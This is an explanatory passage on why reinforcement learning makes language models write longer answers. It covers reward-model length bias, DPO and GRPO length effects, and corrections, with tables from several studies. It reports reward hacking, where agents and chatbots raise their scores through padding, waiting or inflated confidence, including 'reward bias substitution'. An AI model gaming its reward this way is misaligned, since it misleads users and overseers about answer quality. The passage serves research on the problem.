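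Jena and colleagues made the same change in their grid worlds. With a constant reward of 0.69 per step, the agents never completed a task, almost the same result as with the positive form and 1,000 demonstrations. The table shows the results for the negative form.

| Source of the negative reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
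| Constant, −0.69 per step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |

Without any demonstrations, the agent learned the task in the empty room, where reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, but it never managed to open the red door before the blue one. The sign of the reward therefore seems to determine whether an agent seeks or avoids an ending, while the demonstrations mostly help it learn which ending to seek and how to get there. The demonstrations can't always overcome the effect of the sign, since some agents still ran to the time limit despite having them.

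Demonstrators have more influence on progress rewards, because their pauses and retries become part of the labels. Cutting a ten-second pause out of a video would remove the error it causes. But the error also depends on the researchers' choice to treat time as progress, since the demonstrator may have paused only to get a better grip on the joystick. Better demonstrations also wouldn't stop an agent from waiting at 90% if the agent's reward is its level of progress and success ends the episode. The figures of 86.4 for waiting and 5.5 for finishing already apply to software that measures progress perfectly.

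## How training enlarges a small preference for longer answers

In Anthropic's collection of human choices, the preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on these choices, and it wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The same happened with summaries of Reddit posts, where the preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. Training must have enlarged these differences, which are too small to explain a doubling by themselves.

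### From the choices to the reward model

For each of three datasets, Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to score highly on it. The table shows the role length played at each stage, from the data to the finished chatbot. The correlation measures how closely the reward model's scores follow length among eight answers to the same question, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

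| Dataset and source of the preferences | Longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (hired raters) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack (upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD (instructions to a language model) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 | 94 |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest preference for longer answers, but the strongest correlation and the largest increase in length. A slight preference in the data therefore doesn't guarantee a slight effect on the chatbot. Three datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish a general rule, though, and the Stack answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

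The WebGPT reward model may depend so heavily on length because it learned little else. It predicted only 61.5% of the choices in its test set, compared with 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD. Always picking the longer answer would have got 55.7% right. The correlation measures only how consistently the score follows length, so it will be high for a reward model that has learned almost nothing else, even if each extra word adds very little to the score.

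Singhal and colleagues found support for this by recording, over five passes through the training data, how far each reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When a model became confident about a pair, it had usually picked the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The models therefore seem to learn to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs, and the pattern was clearest for WebGPT. A reward model with nearly twice as many parameters was only slightly more accurate.

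### Why a slight lean can decide almost every answer

Reinforcement learning can enlarge the lean further, even if the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting chatbot, the best possible result of the training has a known form, which Lamparth and colleagues also use:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R / λ)

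R is the reward model's score. Suppose the model has learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it then scores long answers 0.23 higher than short ones. If the starting chatbot is equally likely to write a long or a short answer, the formula gives these results:

| Strength of the drift penalty (λ) | Chance of a long answer after training |
|---|---|
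| 1 | 55.7% |
| 0.12 | 87% |
| 0.04 | 99.7% |

With λ at 1, the chatbot writes long answers as often as the raters chose them. With a weaker penalty, it writes them almost every time. Singhal and colleagues normally set λ to 0.04, but their training stopped after 150 to 200 steps, so it may not have reached the result the formula predicts. When they raised λ to 0.12, the average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, as expected. But length barely changed on the other two datasets, so the drift penalty can't fully explain the longer answers.

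Raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but that is an average over questions, and some of them probably needed only a short answer. Training against a reward model that has learned only the average will lengthen those answers too.

### How much of the improvement is length

Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band to find out what the chatbots had learned besides length. If 100-token answers score the same as before, but the chatbot now writes 230-token answers, the whole rise in reward comes from the added length.

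Among answers of similar length, the rise in reward was only 2% of the overall rise on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15% with the stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The method also attributes to length any reward gained from what the extra words say, so the other 98% of the rise on WebGPT could include useful information as well as padding.

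In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of that length gets a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer gets 0.5, regardless of content. The table shows how often each kind of answer beat one from the starting chatbot, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
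|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Training on length only, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting chatbot | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The win rates come from OpenAI language models that simulate human raters, and these models may themselves be biased toward longer answers. Park and colleagues mention earlier work in which a chatbot's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers. With 500 questions per dataset, differences of one or two percentage points could also be due to chance.

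The judges can't have been going by length alone, though. On WebGPT, the chatbot trained on length won 56% of its comparisons with answers of 118 tokens, while the longest of eight ordinary answers won 48% with 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discourages repetitive text, so a chatbot that has to write more writes more descriptively. If so, training on length alone can improve an answer's content. The learned reward models, trained on thousands of comparisons, did no better than a target length.

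### Taking length out of the choices

If the preference for longer answers in the data causes the reward model to depend on length, removing that preference should remove the dependence. Singhal and colleagues tried this by balancing the data. For example, if the preferred answer was about 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 400, they dropped 100 of the 500.

| Dataset | Correlation before balancing | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
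|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length but left a reward model that was barely better than guessing. This suggests that the original model had learned little besides length from the human choices. Balancing also discards at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from having less data.

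RLCD is harder to explain, because the scores still followed length closely after balancing. The reward model may have learned to recognise detail rather than length. If longer answers usually contain more detail, such a model would score them higher even after balancing has stopped length from predicting the winner in its training data.

The Stack results are the best evidence that the reward model controls the length of the chatbot's answers. The chatbot trained with the balanced reward model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinarily trained chatbot's answers 57% of the time. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on choices about harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often the best answer. That model's scores fell slightly as length rose, with a correlation of about −0.3, and the chatbot trained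 with it didn't write longer answers. Whether reinforcement learning lengthens answers therefore depends on what it rewards.

The WebGPT reward model could also rely less on length without losing accuracy. The researchers added artificial pairs that labeled a rejected answer to the right question as better than a preferred answer to a different question. These pairs teach the model to check whether an answer addresses the question. The correlation between the model's scores and answer length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. The chatbot trained on this model wrote 139 tokens on average instead of 230 and did about as well with the simulated judges.

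### Changing length and content separately

A more direct test is to change an answer's length without changing its meaning and see whether the reward model changes its choice. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrote answers in two ways. To change only the length, they added or removed filler and repetition. To change only the content, they removed or replaced details but kept the answer within its original length band, one of five. A classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

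Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. The researchers make several shorter versions of A and longer versions of B, and have the model score each new pair. If the ranking reverses in at least five of the eight comparisons that four versions of each answer produce, the researchers conclude that A had scored higher because of its length. They then use the shortened A and the original B as a new training pair, with B marked as the better answer. They also add pairs in which an original answer is marked as better than an equally long version with worse content.

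Reward models trained on these pairs depended less on length, and the chatbots trained on them wrote more concise answers. The reversals are stronger evidence about the cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the length themselves.

The new labels are less certain because they come from the reward model's reversals, not from people. A rater who chose A for its clear explanation might still prefer it after it has been shortened. The rewriting could also have made A clumsier, in which case the reversal may be correct. Showing some of the new pairs to raters would test whether B is better.

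*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues) argues that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they ignored people's legitimate reasons for preferring longer answers. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one, which seems to be a related problem.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of length without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. They averaged these lists for long correct solutions and for short correct solutions to the same problems, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then removed that direction from the list for every new answer. If the list were (3, 4) and the first number represented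 length, the corrected list would be (0, 4).

The correction reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older reward model that favoured long answers. This result came from a varied set of questions, although the researchers had found the direction using only school mathematics. Average accuracy on the same questions across all five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Most of those models didn't strongly favour long answers before the correction, so the average is weak evidence of how much accuracy the older model lost.

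The newer reward models also depend much less on length than those of 2023. When Fein and colleagues had the models score 64 answers to each question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for Singhal and colleagues' models. The correction reduced it to 0.04. The two studies used different questions and answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reward models have improved.

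Other corrections estimate how much length adds to the reward and subtract that amount. Many subtract the same amount for every extra word, but *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward.

A correction can look successful only because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues tested another method that fits a curve. Across answers to many different questions, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, four newer reward models now scored longer answers lower, and for three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original one. The correlation across questions partly reflects how long an answer each question needs, since a question about tax law may need a longer answer than one about a capital city. Chatbot training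 compares answers to the same question, so the correlation within each question matters more.

### What can take the place of length

A correction that shortens answers can still make them worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained small Llama chatbots on a recent reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four chatbots with each penalty.

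| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the chatbot's answers, but it also made the chatbot more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call this shift reward bias substitution: when training can no longer raise the score through length, it does so through another feature that the reward model rewards.

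When training penalizes length, a model could plausibly learn to sound more confident instead. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" lengthen an answer, and reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that contain them. Fein and colleagues found that adding such a phrase to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking those answers by an average of 22.6%. Removing the phrase therefore reduces the length penalty and also tends to raise the reward model's score.

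A simpler explanation for the fall in trivia accuracy may be that the length penalty led the chatbot to leave out words it would have used to work out the answer. This could cause more mistakes whether or not the chatbot was also learning to earn reward by sounding confident. Training with the same length penalty but a reward that ignores expressed confidence would help to separate these explanations.

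Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed collection of answers can't always detect substitution. In their example, the reward model, the correction and the test results are identical in four cases, and only the starting chatbot differs. After training, one chatbot simply improves, one improves but picks up a new bias, one exchanges the old bias for a new one, and one gets worse. Knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help, because the trained chatbots write different answers from the ones in the test, so researchers have to examine what the trained chatbot writes. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough information about other features to rule out substitution.

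### Training on choices without a reward model

Park and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate reward model because the chatbot's own probabilities take the place of the reward:

score of an answer = β · log(new probability / starting probability)

β sets the strength of the drift penalty, as λ does above. Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes every token in an answer 5% more likely. The score of a 100-token answer rises by about 0.5, and that of a 300-token answer by about 1.5. The same small change to each token has three times the effect on the longer answer.

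*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that direct preference optimization (DPO) is sensitive to length because an answer's length influences the probability the model gives it. The paper's modified method reduces this influence, and produced answers that were 10% to 40% shorter and did better in tests.

The sum doesn't favour long answers by itself. Training strongly raises the score of a longer answer that won, but it can lower the score of one that lost just as strongly. A slight preference for longer answers in the data could therefore make training favour length. Without that preference, the formula alone doesn't show whether answers would get longer or shorter.

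In Park and colleagues' experiments, chatbots with a smaller β wrote longer answers, as the earlier calculation with λ predicts. Many of these answers were far longer than anything in the data, so no rater had judged answers that long. But length was only weakly related to how far the chatbot had drifted, so it wasn't just a sign of drift.

To counter the growth, Park and colleagues adjusted the formula to attribute part of each choice to length. With a setting of 0.01 per token, an answer that is 50 tokens longer starts with a lead of 0.5, or a 62% chance of winning. The chatbot therefore has less to learn from a pair if the longer answer won, and more if the shorter one did. After this training, the chatbot's answers were only slightly longer than before. When GPT-4 judged answers of the same average length, the best corrected chatbots had win rates nearly 20% higher than uncorrected ones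 in conversation and nearly 15% higher in summaries. Much of the length that ordinary training adds therefore doesn't seem necessary for better answers.

Singhal and colleagues also trained models directly on their three datasets, without a separate reward model. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than those with a reward model.

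### Longer answers without any raters

When developers train models to solve mathematics problems, they often use a program to check the final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a human preference for length cannot affect it. Yet the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, grew steadily longer during this kind of training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth came from a division step in the training formula.

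The formula is part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and each answer gets a score relative to the group. If two of four answers are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The score divided by the answer's length sets how strongly GRPO encourages or discourages each token.

| Answer | Tokens | Relative score | Push on each token |
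|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Right and long | 800 | +1 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong and short | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong and long | 800 | −1 | −0.00125 |

Each token of a long wrong answer is penalized only a quarter as much as each token of a short one. The model therefore learns to make its wrong answers longer and its right answers shorter. Liu and colleagues correct this by dividing by the same fixed number for every answer. Another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026), so every token counts equally.

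Liu and colleagues trained a small model to solve competition problems, using either GRPO or their corrected version of it. At first, answers grew longer with both versions as the model got better, so some of the growth may have been useful. Later, GRPO kept lengthening the answers even as improvement slowed, but the corrected version prevented this. The model trained with the corrected version also gave much shorter wrong answers in tests.

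Whether GRPO lengthens answers overall depends on how many of them are wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard questions produce more wrong answers, so training on these questions favours longer answers until the model can solve most of them. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. This supports the idea that training on wrong answers causes much of the growth in length.

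The effect can be small. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to school mathematics problems had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while right answers had stayed at 212. Wrong answers were already longer before training, probably because hard problems take more working. Some of the later growth could have the same cause, because as a model learns to solve the easier problems, the ones it still gets wrong are harder and its attempts at them may be longer.

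The same division can also shorten answers. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the division matters little there. In GSPO, a related method, a limit on how much the model can change in one step discards many more tokens. The remaining updates come mostly from right answers, and the model's answers keep getting shorter.

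Training on human feedback may have the same fault. Liu and colleagues checked five popular programs for proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning method that Singhal and colleagues used. All five divided by answer length, although the method's formula doesn't. Singhal and colleagues had trained their chatbots with one of these programs, TRL. If their 2023 version also did this, it could have caused some of the growth from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT. It was probably not the main cause, since the same training shortened answers on the balanced Stack data and didn't lengthen them when the reward was for harmlessness.
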